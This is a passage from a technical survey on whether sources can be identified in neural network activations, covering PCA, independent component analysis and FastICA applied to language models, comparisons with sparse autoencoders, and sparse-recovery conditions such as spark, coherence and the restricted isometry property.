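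If only some of the sources are Gaussian, the rotation affects only those. In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2024) show this for two Gaussian sources among many others. They recombine the two into a new independent pair and adjust the two matching columns of the mixing matrix, leaving the other sources and columns unchanged.

### Factor rotation and principal components

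Statisticians met this problem long before neural networks, in factor analysis, which explains a set of measurements, such as scores on school tests, by a few Gaussian factors plus noise. An analysis might explain the scores by verbal and numerical ability. Rotating these factors by 45 degrees gives general ability and relative strength in words or numbers, which fit the scores equally well. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this the factor rotation indeterminacy. Because the data do not determine the rotation, factor analysts usually choose one that makes the weights easy to interpret.

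Principal component analysis (PCA) also chooses the rotation by convention. Its first direction is the one along which the activations vary most, and each later direction is the one with the most variance among those at right angles to all earlier ones. For the two neurons with variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, these directions are about (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). They match neither the original columns, (1, 0) and (1, 1), nor the rotated ones, which point along (2, 1) and (0, 1). PCA's directions are at right angles whatever the sources are. With uncorrelated sources, PCA finds the true directions only if those are at right angles and the sources contribute different amounts of variance.

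When the amounts are equal, PCA also violates Hadamard's continuity condition. Suppose half of all inputs are in French and half mention a dog. If the two are slightly positively correlated, the first principal direction is (0.14, 0.99), midway between the French and dog directions. If they are slightly negatively correlated, it is (0.99, −0.14), which contrasts French with dogs. Both correlations can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a tiny change in the data can rotate the first principal direction by 90 degrees.

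When the variances differ clearly, PCA returns nearly the same directions from any large sample, but those directions need not be the true sources. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, where independent fits agree with each other, from structural identifiability, where a fit agrees with the process that generated the data. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adopt the statistical version for sparse autoencoders. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if any two independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes after reordering and sign changes. Researchers can test for this agreement on a real network, where nobody knows the true sources. Nelson and colleagues describe it as a prerequisite for recovering the true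 sources, but the PCA example shows that it is not sufficient.

### More sources than dimensions

Recall that with more sources than dimensions, infinitely many codes fit each activation even if A is known. For example, take two neurons and three sources with the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. To make the example concrete, let the sources stand for "is written in French", "mentions a dog" and "mentions a French bulldog". A code for the activation (1, 1) must satisfy

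s₁ + s₃/√2 = 1
s₂ + s₃/√2 = 1

Setting s₃ = √2·t gives s₁ = s₂ = 1 − t, so the code (1 − t, 1 − t, √2·t) is exact for every real number t.

| t | Code | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | A French text that mentions a dog |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | All three sources at moderate strength |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1.41) | A text, not in French, about a French bulldog |
| 2 | (−1, −1, 2.83) | A strong bulldog source, partly cancelled by the other two |

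Any two of these codes differ by a multiple of (1, 1, −√2), which A maps to zero. The vectors that A maps to zero form its null space, which has at least n − d dimensions. With a million sources in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the code can change in at least 995,904 independent directions without changing the activation.

The pseudoinverse recovers the sources when there are no more sources than dimensions. With more sources, it still returns the code with the smallest sum of squares, which is t = 0.5 in the example. If the text was only about a French bulldog, this answer spreads one source over three. Choosing the code with the fewest non-zero entries would give t = 1 instead, which is correct for that text but wrong for a French text about some other dog.

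### Identifying the matrix and identifying the code

Whether the data determine the matrix A is a separate question from whether A and an activation together determine the code. Barin Pacela and colleagues call the first dictionary identifiability and the second code-level identifiability. When the columns of A are linearly independent and there is no noise, A and the activation always determine the code. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that with noise, even a known matrix leaves some uncertainty about the sources.

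In the overcomplete case, the data can determine the matrix without determining the codes. Wang and Seigal cite an earlier theorem that if the sources are independent and none is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines A, up to the order and scale of its columns, as long as no two columns are parallel. If the three sources above met these conditions, researchers could recover all three columns from enough activations, but the activation (1, 1) would still have a different code for every value of t. Researchers who decompose images may need only the columns, which are the image components, but a researcher who wants to know which concepts are present in a particular text needs the code.

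A single Gaussian source can make the matrix ambiguous too, although it is harmless in the square case. Wang and Seigal demonstrate this with the same three columns, apart from the length of the last. Let e₁ and e₂ be exponentially distributed, let g₁ and g₂ be standard Gaussians, and let all four be independent. The activation

x = (e₁ + g₁ + g₂, e₂ + 2g₂)

has two exact decompositions.

| Columns of A | Sources |
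|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | e₁, e₂ − g₁ + g₂, g₁ + g₂ |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) | e₁ + g₁, e₂, g₂ |

The sources in each row are independent because g₁ + g₂ and g₂ − g₁ are uncorrelated Gaussians, and each row has exactly one Gaussian source. Even with unlimited activations, we could not tell whether the third column points along (1, 1) or (1, 2).

Limiting the number of active sources does not always fix the code either. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries permit no unique sparse encoder. With such a dictionary, for any continuous encoder that uses at most k sources per input and uses every source at least sometimes, there is another continuous encoder that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different sources on a non-negligible share of inputs. For instance, in the three-column example with k = 2, the activation (2, 1) has the codes (2, 1, 0), (1,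 0, √2) and (0, −1, 2√2), each with two active sources. Two training runs could therefore learn exactly the same dictionary but identify different concepts as active.

The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. Sparse codes are unique when the matrix meets suitable conditions, but it is less clear whether real networks satisfy them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, strong overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in language models, which allows several sparse codes to produce the same activation. The review suggests that it might help to fine-tune the language model around a fixed sparse autoencoder, so that the model's activations become sparse combinations of directions with little overlap. This largely preserves the model's performance, but the codes then describe the fine-tuned model, which may not represent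 concepts as the original did.

### Impossibility theorems for nonlinear mixing

The ambiguity is much larger if the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that infinitely many solutions then always exist, even if the sources are independent. They published a journal version in 1999. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the basic construction to work by Darmois in 1952. Given two measurements x₁ and x₂, define

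z = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, z is their weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so z is independent of height. Height and z together determine weight, so height counts as a source if independence is the only criterion. The same construction works starting from weight, or from any smooth combination of the two. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that independence alone would let any observed variable pass as a source. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) adds that the construction produces independent outputs even when the true sources are dependent. When the mixing is unrestricted, independent outputs are therefore no evidence that the sources have been found.

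Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each coordinate follows one factor of variation in the data. Their proof carries the Gaussian rotation over to other distributions:

1. Replace the value of each source by its percentile.
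2. Replace each percentile by the value that has the same percentile in a standard Gaussian distribution.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian vector so that every coordinate mixes all the others.
4. Undo the first two replacements.

If f is the whole operation, the new sources f(s) have exactly the same distribution as s, but each depends on all of the old ones. If g is the original mixing function, a model that first undoes f and then applies g produces the same data from the new sources. Therefore, no method that uses only the data can determine which set of sources is the true one.

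Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true labels. They leave open that disentanglement can work in practice, but conclude that it requires assumptions about both the model and the data, which researchers should state openly.

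For linear mixtures, the theorem poses little problem unless the sources are Gaussian. If x = As and f(s) replaces s, the new mixing function has to undo f before applying A. When the sources are not Gaussian, f is nonlinear, so the new mixing is also nonlinear and the assumption of linear mixing rules it out. Gresele and colleagues list linear mixing with independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian, as an identifiable case. The theorem also assumes that the sources have a probability density, which a source lacks if it is exactly zero on a sizeable share of inputs.

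Linearity is thus one of the assumptions that make recovery possible, and evidence that a layer's activations are linear in the sources is also evidence that an unmixing method could find them. Other restrictions on the mixing can also help. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves identifiability for conformal maps, which can be nonlinear but preserve angles locally. The impossibility results also treat each observation as a separate random draw. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that the sources of a time series can be identifiable even under nonlinear mixing, because independence must then hold across time lags too.

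### Claims that survive the ambiguity

These ambiguities do not affect a claim about a network if the claim is equally true of every solution that fits. Claims about the reconstruction meet this condition, because (AM)(M⁻¹s) is the same vector for every invertible M. For the same reason, as Shi and colleagues note, accurate reconstruction cannot show which of several explanations of the same data is right.

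The data also determine the subspace that the columns of A span, since AM and A have the same span. If ten concepts account for the activity of 10,000 neurons, a researcher can find the ten-dimensional subspace without knowing any of the ten directions. In superposition, knowing the subspace is usually uninformative, because the columns span the entire activation space.

With uncorrelated sources of variance one in the square case, similarities between codes survive as well. For two inputs with activations x and x′,

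s·s′ = xᵀC⁻¹x′

and the right-hand side contains only quantities that researchers can measure. They can therefore say how similar the codes of two texts are, but not which sources the texts share.

Without a further assumption, the data do not settle claims about individual sources, such as the direction of a source, its value on a given input or the number of sources that are active. The same problem affects a common type of experiment, in which researchers set one source to zero and observe how the network's output changes. In the three-column example, deleting the "French bulldog" source from the activation (1, 1) leaves (1 − t, 1 − t), which is the original activation if t = 0, the zero vector if t = 1 and the reversed activation (−1, −1) if t = 2. Researchers can measure the network's response to each of these vectors, but which one represents "the text without the French bulldog" depends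 on the choice of t.

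## Separating sources by statistical independence

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses among the possible solutions by assuming that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one source gives no information about the others. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined ICA as the search for the linear transformation that makes its outputs as independent as possible, and presented it as an extension of principal component analysis, which removes correlations but no other kind of dependence.

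*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) illustrates the difference between uncorrelated and independent variables with a pair that is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The two variables are uncorrelated but dependent, because whenever the first is 1 or −1, the second must be 0. The average product of their squares is therefore 0, whereas it would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if they were independent.

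When there are as many sources as dimensions, ICA has three steps:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average activation from every activation.
2. Whiten the result, which for uncorrelated sources leaves only a rotation to undo. Call the whitened activation z.
3. Find the rotation that makes the outputs least Gaussian.

The third step relies on the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent random quantities tend towards a Gaussian distribution. Even a mixture of two independent sources is usually closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves, so the least Gaussian outputs should be single sources. Hyvärinen and Oja also give a more exact reason. They define the negentropy J(u) of an output u as the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance minus the entropy of u. It is zero only if u is Gaussian. For uncorrelated outputs with variance one, the mutual information, which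 is zero only if the outputs are independent, is

I(u₁, …, u_d) = constant − [J(u₁) + … + J(u_d)]

The rotation with the greatest total negentropy therefore also gives the most independent outputs. This holds for any data, including data that were not generated by independent sources.

### Kurtosis of a two-source mixture

Excess kurtosis is a simpler measure of non-Gaussianity. For an output u with mean zero and variance one, it is

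kurt(u) = E[u⁴] − 3

where E stands for the average. It is 0 for a Gaussian, positive for most distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails, and negative for flat ones. The Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked, has an excess kurtosis of 3. The uniform distribution has −1.2.

Take two independent sources with variance one. After whitening, every candidate output has the form u = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ for some angle θ. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies this unnormalised kurtosis by c⁴. Two Laplace sources therefore give

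kurt(u) = 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

| Angle θ | Two Laplace sources | Two uniform sources | Two Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (source 1) | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 15° | 2.63 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.88 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 90° (source 2) | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |

In the first two cases, the absolute value is largest exactly where the output is a single source and smallest at 45 degrees, where the two sources contribute equally. When both sources are Gaussian, the curve is flat because every angle gives the same value. If only source 2 is Gaussian, the kurtosis is 3cos⁴θ. The peak at 0 degrees gives source 1, and source 2 must then lie at right angles to it.

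Excess kurtosis also indicates which concepts ICA can find easily. A source that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. This is 95 for a concept present in 1% of texts, 15 at 5% and −2 at 50%. Rare concepts are strongly non-Gaussian, so ICA partly overlaps with methods for finding sparse sources. At p ≈ 0.21 the excess kurtosis is zero although the source is far from Gaussian, so a search based on kurtosis alone could miss it.

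### Why independence identifies the sources

*On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) reports that Ans, Hérault and Jutten showed in 1985 that blind separation was possible, before anyone could explain why. Comon explained it in the early 1990s. His theorem assumes that x = As, where the matrix A is invertible and the sources s are independent, with none constant and at most one Gaussian. Any invertible linear transformation of x with independent outputs then recovers the sources, up to order, sign and scale. Wang and Seigal note that the result also holds for fewer sources than dimensions, provided that the columns of A are linearly independent.

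The proof rests on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published independently in 1953. Form two weighted sums of the same independent sources:

y = α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ
y′ = β₁s₁ + … + βₙsₙ

If y and y′ are independent, then every source that appears in both sums is Gaussian or constant. A shared source normally makes two sums dependent, but Gaussian sources can be an exception, as in the earlier pair s₁ + s₂ and s₂ − s₁.

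Pavan and Miranda outline a proof with characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable is the average of e^(itx), and it determines the variable's distribution. Let ψ be its logarithm. Because the sources are independent of each other and y is independent of y′,

ψ_y(t) + ψ_y′(t′) = Σ ψᵢ(αᵢt + βᵢt′)

The left side is a function of t plus a function of t′, but the right side has a term containing both t and t′ for each source that the two sums share. These terms can add up to the form on the left only if each of them is a polynomial, and Marcinkiewicz proved that only constants and Gaussians have a polynomial ψ. If several sources enter both sums in the same proportion, the proof first treats them as one source, then uses Cramér's theorem that a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if each of them is Gaussian or constant.

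Comon's theorem follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Let u = Ms be a set of independent outputs, and scale the sources and outputs to variance one. M is then orthogonal, so for any two outputs j and k, the products m_jl·m_kl sum to zero over all sources l. If source i appears in both outputs, its term is not zero, so at least one other source must also appear in both. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem both of these sources are Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption that at most one is. Each source therefore appears in only one output, and M can only reorder the sources and change their signs. The argument compares two outputs at a time, so the outputs only need to be pairwise independent.

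Brain recordings provide a test in which some of the sources are known. In an experiment that Hyvärinen and Oja describe, Vigário and colleagues measured a person's magnetic brain signals on 122 channels while the person blinked, moved their eyes and clenched their teeth, with a digital watch a metre away. ICA returned separate components for the muscles, horizontal eye movements, blinks and heartbeat. It also returned one for the watch after the researchers filtered out slow signals. Independence is a plausible assumption for these sources because they have separate physical causes, but it is less plausible for concepts in a text.

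### The FastICA algorithm

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja introduced in 1997, is a widely used way to find the rotation. It starts from a random unit-length vector w and repeats

w ← E[z g(w·z)] − E[g′(w·z)] w
w ← w/‖w‖

until w stops changing direction. Here E is the average over all whitened activations z, and g is the derivative of a contrast function G, whose average measures how far the output w·z is from Gaussian.

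The FastICA update is a simplified form of Newton's method. At an optimum among unit-length vectors, E[z g(w·z)] = βw for some number β. Newton's method would solve this equation by inverting the matrix E[zzᵀg′(w·z)] − βI at every step. Since the covariance of z is the identity matrix, FastICA approximates E[zzᵀg′(w·z)] by E[g′(w·z)]I, which replaces the matrix inversion with division by a number.

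With kurtosis as the contrast, G(u) = u⁴/4 and g(u) = u³. For the two Laplace sources, the update replaces the angle θ with one whose tangent is tan³θ. Starting from 40 degrees, the angle falls to 30.6, 11.7 and 0.5 degrees in three steps, and a fourth step brings it within 0.0001 degrees of source 1. Starting above 45 degrees leads to source 2 instead.

To find several components, FastICA must stop different vectors from converging on the same source. It can estimate the vectors one at a time, keeping each orthogonal to those already found, or update them all together and make them orthogonal after every step. Updating them together keeps errors in the first component from carrying over to the rest.

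The contrast function is one of three practical choices that affect the result. Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers because it raises every value to the fourth power. In a sample of a million activations, one that is 100 standard deviations from the mean adds about 100 to the estimated kurtosis. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as G(u) = log cosh u. The same activation adds only about 0.0001 to the average of G.

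Researchers must also choose the number of components, which cannot exceed the number of dimensions. They often drop directions with little variance during whitening, which can reduce noise and overfitting. Musil and Mareček point out in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test* (2022) that ICA returns as many components as the user requests even if there are fewer sources, and the surplus components contain only noise. They also note that every run gives a slightly different result because the starting vectors are random. Researchers therefore have to decide how many runs to make and which components recur often enough to trust. A component that recurs may still be a mixture, since the algorithm finds non-Gaussian directions whether or not independent sources exist. Hyvärinen and Oja call the search for such directions "projection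 pursuit" when it does not assume independent sources.

### From word vectors to language models

Later work applied ICA to learned word vectors instead of word counts. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) ran it separately on 300-dimensional vectors for 50,000 words in each of seven languages. "Ferrari" scored high on one component for cars and another for Italian. Many components had close counterparts across languages, such as those for ships and the sea, plants, and first names. Principal components matched less well. The researchers used translations only to compare the finished components, so the agreement reflects structure that the languages' word vectors share.

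In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to the language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected one million activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and updates. They also analysed each model's input embeddings, which represent tokens without context.

Standard FastICA often failed on these activations. A few tokens have extremely large activations, and a few components keep oscillating when the rest have settled. Liu and Han made three changes. They divided each activation by its length before centring. If some components had not settled within the allowed number of steps, they accepted the layer as long as 95% had, and marked the others as unstable. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16. The first two changes raised the number of GPT-2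 layers with an acceptable fit from 2 to 10 out of 12:

| GPT-2 activations | All components must settle | 95% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | 2 layers | 6 layers |
| Divided by length | 8 layers | 10 layers |

The total number of steps also fell by 21.5%. However, dividing by length conflicts somewhat with the theory. If x = As, the normalised activation has the same mixing matrix, but its sources are sᵢ/‖x‖. Because these sources share a divisor, they are generally dependent even if the original sources were independent.

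The resulting components had much higher kurtosis than random directions, which were close to Gaussian. Because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, this shows that the optimisation worked but not that the components are sources. Features from public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fell in between, although SAEs aren't trained to maximise kurtosis. The comparison probably understates how non-Gaussian SAE features are, because Liu and Han projected the activations onto the decoder directions, where overlapping features interfere, instead of using the sparse values that the encoders compute.

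One test of how much context a component needs starts from a single token and adds the preceding text one token at a time until the component ranks among the 15 strongest. Most components in early layers responded to one token or a short phrase, while components that needed more than ten tokens were often most common in middle layers. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context (rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50). A search for non-Gaussian directions may therefore find narrow, local patterns more readily than broad themes.

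Expert annotators then examined 150 components, 50 chosen at random from those that had settled in each model. They labelled 142 and had high confidence in 127 of the labels. Most labels described a word or phrase, and others described a topic, a sentence structure or the repetition of earlier text. For each of the 127, a second expert wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not. This expert found 121 labels supported and six partly supported. One GPT-2 component, labelled as gaming language, scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about dinner. The second expert knew the original labels. The audit covered only ICA components, so it gives no success rate for SAE features or random directions.

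### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han compared ICA with public SAEs on two tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for such methods. In sparse probing, a classifier must detect a concept, such as the topic of a news article, from only a few features. Averaged over eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the SAEs and more accurate than principal component analysis. On one Gemma layer, ICA outperformed SAEs with smaller dictionaries, so its compactness alone does not explain its performance. Because a component's value can be positive or negative, the test treated the two signs as separate features.

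The other test removes the features most closely tied to one concept and measures whether classifiers for other concepts still work. ICA did better than the SAEs when the researchers removed a small or moderate number of features, but the SAEs matched or sometimes beat it when they removed more. ICA has so few components that removing many of them disturbs much of the activation. Liu and Han caution that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings. Both tests measure usefulness for chosen concepts, so a component that mixes two related sources could do well on either.

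ICA and SAEs find partly the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Among the audited components, the median similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in all three models, and individual values ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. The best match among 16,000 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.09, or somewhat higher if both methods tend to find high-variance directions. When the similarity was moderate or high, the SAE feature was often active on the same token as the ICA component. In one example sentence, a financial ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while most SAE features peaked on a single token.

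ICA also requires far fewer resources. It needed one million activations per layer, compared with 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma models. Liu and Han recommend ICA for a first look at a model, then SAEs where a finer description is worth the extra resources.

### Dependence between concepts

ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent, which is doubtful for text because related concepts tend to occur together. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) measured how much dependence remains after ICA on 300-dimensional word vectors. For each pair of components, they averaged the product of the squares, which is 1 if the components are independent. This average was 1.93 for a component about dishes paired with one about beer, and 0.99 for the dishes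 component paired with one about statesmen and philosophers. When the language model GPT-4o mini compared a component's most dependent partner with a weakly dependent one, it rated the former as more closely related to the component in 69% of comparisons and the latter in 27%. The word vectors are therefore probably not a linear mixture of 300 independent sources.

Dependence of this kind need not spoil the result. Suppose that two sources tend to be strong in the same texts, so that s₁ = ve₁ and s₂ = ve₂. Here e₁ and e₂ are independent Laplace variables with variance one, and v is a shared strength, independent of both, with E[v²] = 1 and E[v⁴] = 2. The average product of squares is then 2, about the same as for dishes and beer. The kurtosis of a mixture at angle θ is

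kurt(u) = 3 + 6(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

which is 9 at each source and 6 halfway between them. The peaks still mark the sources, even though the sources are dependent.

Correlation between sources does more damage, because whitening forces the outputs to be uncorrelated. If "is written in French" and "mentions Paris" have a correlation of 0.6, no pair of ICA outputs can match both sources. In the closest possible pair, each output has a correlation of 0.95 with its own source and 0.32 with the other. The mean correlation coefficient would be 0.95, which looks like near-perfect recovery even though each output mixes the two sources. ICA may also return a worse pair, since it maximizes non-Gaussianity rather than closeness to the sources.

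### ICA with more sources than dimensions

Standard ICA returns at most d components, but a layer in superposition has more than d sources, so each component is unavoidably a mixture. The component w·x contains source i with weight w·aᵢ, and if the columns of A are in general position, a non-zero w can be orthogonal to at most d − 1 of them. With a million sources and 4,096 dimensions, at least 995,905 sources therefore contribute to every component. Most of these contributions may be small, and most sources are inactive on a given text, so a component can still be a good detector for one concept even though it doesn't recover that source exactly.

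Overcomplete ICA tries to recover all n columns of A. As noted earlier, this is possible in principle if no source is Gaussian and no two columns are parallel. Wang and Seigal settle the case in which one source may be Gaussian. With no parallel columns, the matrix is identifiable exactly when no weighted sum of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ equals bbᵀ for some vector b that is not parallel to any column. The columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) fail this test, because for b = (1, 2)

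bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ

This is why the data in the earlier example could not distinguish (1, 1) from (1, 2). Wang and Seigal prove that, for almost every matrix, the columns are identifiable if n is at most d(d − 1)/2, which is 294,528 for a layer with 768 dimensions. The columns are not identifiable if n exceeds this limit by more than one.

Wang and Seigal's algorithm uses fourth-order cumulants, which extend kurtosis to combinations of four coordinates. For independent sources, the array of these cumulants is a sum with one term per column of the mixing matrix A, weighted by the kurtosis of the corresponding source. Gaussian sources contribute nothing to the sum because their kurtosis is zero. Decomposing the array therefore gives the columns for the non-Gaussian sources, and the covariance matrix then gives the column for the Gaussian source. They tested the method on simulated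 data, image patches and protein measurements. It would be hard to apply directly to a language model, because for activations with 768 dimensions the full array would have about 350 billion entries, or about 15 billion after removing duplicates. Liu and Han leave overcomplete ICA to future work.

Even if A were estimated perfectly, the code would still be a nonlinear function of the activation. Barin Pacela and colleagues compare how many dimensions a layer needs for linear and nonlinear methods to recover a million concepts when 100 are active at once. If the unknown constants in the theoretical bounds are set to 1, nonlinear methods that exploit sparsity need about 920 dimensions and linear methods need about 20,000. A typical layer with 4,096 dimensions would be large enough for the nonlinear methods but not for the linear ones.

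## Using sparsity when the mixing matrix is known

For a layer in superposition, each activation has infinitely many possible codes even when we know A exactly, but sparsity can reduce them to one. If at most k of the n sources are active on any input, we only need to consider codes with at most k non-zero entries. Whether an activation has one such code or several depends on the columns of A.

### The spark condition

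The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) introduced the term, and *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the theory that followed.

Suppose that two codes s and s′, each with at most k non-zero entries, produce the same activation. Then

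A(s − s′) = As − As′ = 0

Suppose two codes s and s′, each with at most k non-zero entries, produce the same activations, so As = As′. Then s − s′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, and A(s − s′) = 0. If the codes differ, some set of 2k or fewer columns of A must be linearly dependent. This is impossible when spark(A), the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns, is greater than 2k, so in that case the two codes are the same.

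The condition spark(A) > 2k is necessary to guarantee that no activation has two different codes with at most k active sources each. If spark(A) ≤ 2k, some non-zero vector v with at most 2k non-zero entries satisfies Av = 0. Splitting the non-zero entries of v between two codes, with at most k in each, and flipping the signs in the second makes v the difference between the codes. The codes differ because v is non-zero, and they give the same activation because Av = 0.

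The earlier matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 has spark 3, since no two columns are parallel but any three vectors in a plane are dependent. The condition 2k < 3 allows only k = 1, so only one-source codes are guaranteed to be unique. The activation (1, 1) has one such code, the French bulldog alone, which is wrong if the text was in French and about some other dog. The theorem rules out a second one-source code but doesn't show that the text had only one source, so the sparse code is correct only if that assumption holds for the text.

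The spark can be as large as d + 1, and a matrix with independent Gaussian entries reaches this value with probability 1. Codes with up to d/2 active sources are then unique, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions can have up to 2,048 active sources, however many columns the dictionary has. This assumes that the activations contain no noise and that the sparsest code can be found.

When the condition fails, a method can still reproduce the activation while getting the code wrong. Giryes and Elad (2013), in *Can We Allow Linear Dependencies in the Dictionary*, give the extreme case of a dictionary that repeats one column n times, so any of n sources explains the data equally well. In a simulation, they built 2,000 columns in 1,000 dimensions and made half of them combinations of three others, which gave a spark of 4. Minimising the sum of absolute source values usually recovered the signal. It almost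 never recovered the code, even when they took as many measurements as the signal had dimensions.

### Coherence and the restricted isometry property

Nobody can compute the spark of a large dictionary by brute force. Testing every set of 200 columns out of a million would take about 10⁸²⁵ tests. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012) proves that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

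Mutual coherence is a cheaper substitute. It is the largest overlap between two different columns,

μ = max |aᵢ·aⱼ| over i ≠ j

for columns of length one. It gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose that p columns are dependent, so that c₁a₁ + … + c_pa_p = 0, and number them so that c₁ is the largest weight in absolute value. The inner product of this sum with a₁ is also zero, which gives |c₁| ≤ (p − 1)μ|c₁| and hence p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. A k-sparse code is therefore unique if

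k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Computing the coherence μ requires only one inner product per pair of columns, but the guarantee it gives is weak. For a million columns in 4,096 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0156 by the Welch bound, so coherence can guarantee recovery of at most 32 active sources. Random columns would typically have a coherence of about 0.11, which guarantees recovery of about five.

This guarantee is weak partly because a single pair of similar columns determines μ. Tropp's *Greed is Good* introduced cumulative coherence, μ₁(k), which is the largest total overlap between one column and any k others. Codes with k active sources are recoverable if μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1. Suppose every column overlaps by 0.4 with one related column, as "is written in French" might with "mentions Paris", and by at most 0.02 with the others. Ordinary coherence then guarantees recovery for only one active source,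 whereas cumulative coherence guarantees it for up to six. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this condition for design, deriving requirements under which an autoencoder's dictionary meets it. The guarantee then applies to codes in that dictionary, which may not be the matrix the network uses.

A large spark also gives little protection against noise, which for a neural network includes everything in the activation that the linear model leaves out. For example, two unit-length columns one degree apart are not parallel, so one-source codes are unique, but noise of length 0.009 is enough to make one source look like the other.

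The restricted isometry property (RIP) excludes such near-collisions. A matrix has the RIP of order 2k with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every vector v with at most 2k non-zero entries. If δ < 1, A maps no such vector to zero except the zero vector itself, so the spark exceeds 2k. Uniqueness requires only the left-hand inequality, and Peng and colleagues build a version of it into their definition of a dictionary.

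The left-hand inequality also limits the effect of noise. Let x = As + e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε, and let ŝ be the sparsest code that reconstructs x to within ε. The true code s also reconstructs x that well, so ŝ has at most k active sources. As and Aŝ both lie within ε of x, hence within 2ε of each other, and the RIP gives the bound that Giryes and Elad state:

‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ)

For the two columns one degree apart, 1 − δ is about 0.00015 and the error can be 162 times as large as the noise. With δ = 0.4, the error is at most 2.6 times as large as the noise.

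However, the RIP is also hard to verify. Computing the RIP constant is NP-hard because, as *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) shows, a fast test for the RIP would also decide whether the spark exceeds a given number. Researchers have measured only a relaxed version of the RIP for trained autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues say it is poorly understood whether these networks learn dictionaries with unique sparse codes.

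### Recovery by ℓ1 minimisation

Uniqueness does not provide a way to find the code. Trying all sets of k columns is hopeless for large k, and finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general. Basis pursuit replaces the count of active sources by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of their absolute values:

minimise |s₁| + … + |sₙ| subject to As = x

Minimising the ℓ1 norm over the codes that reproduce an activation is a linear programme, for which efficient solvers exist. Among the codes for the activation (1, 1), the norm is 2 for "French" plus "dog" and 1.41, the minimum, for the bulldog source alone. The ℓ1 norm favours sparse codes because it is piecewise linear, so a minimum lies at a corner, where some source has just reached zero. The columns of the mixing matrix need equal length, since doubling a column would halve its source's contribution to the norm.

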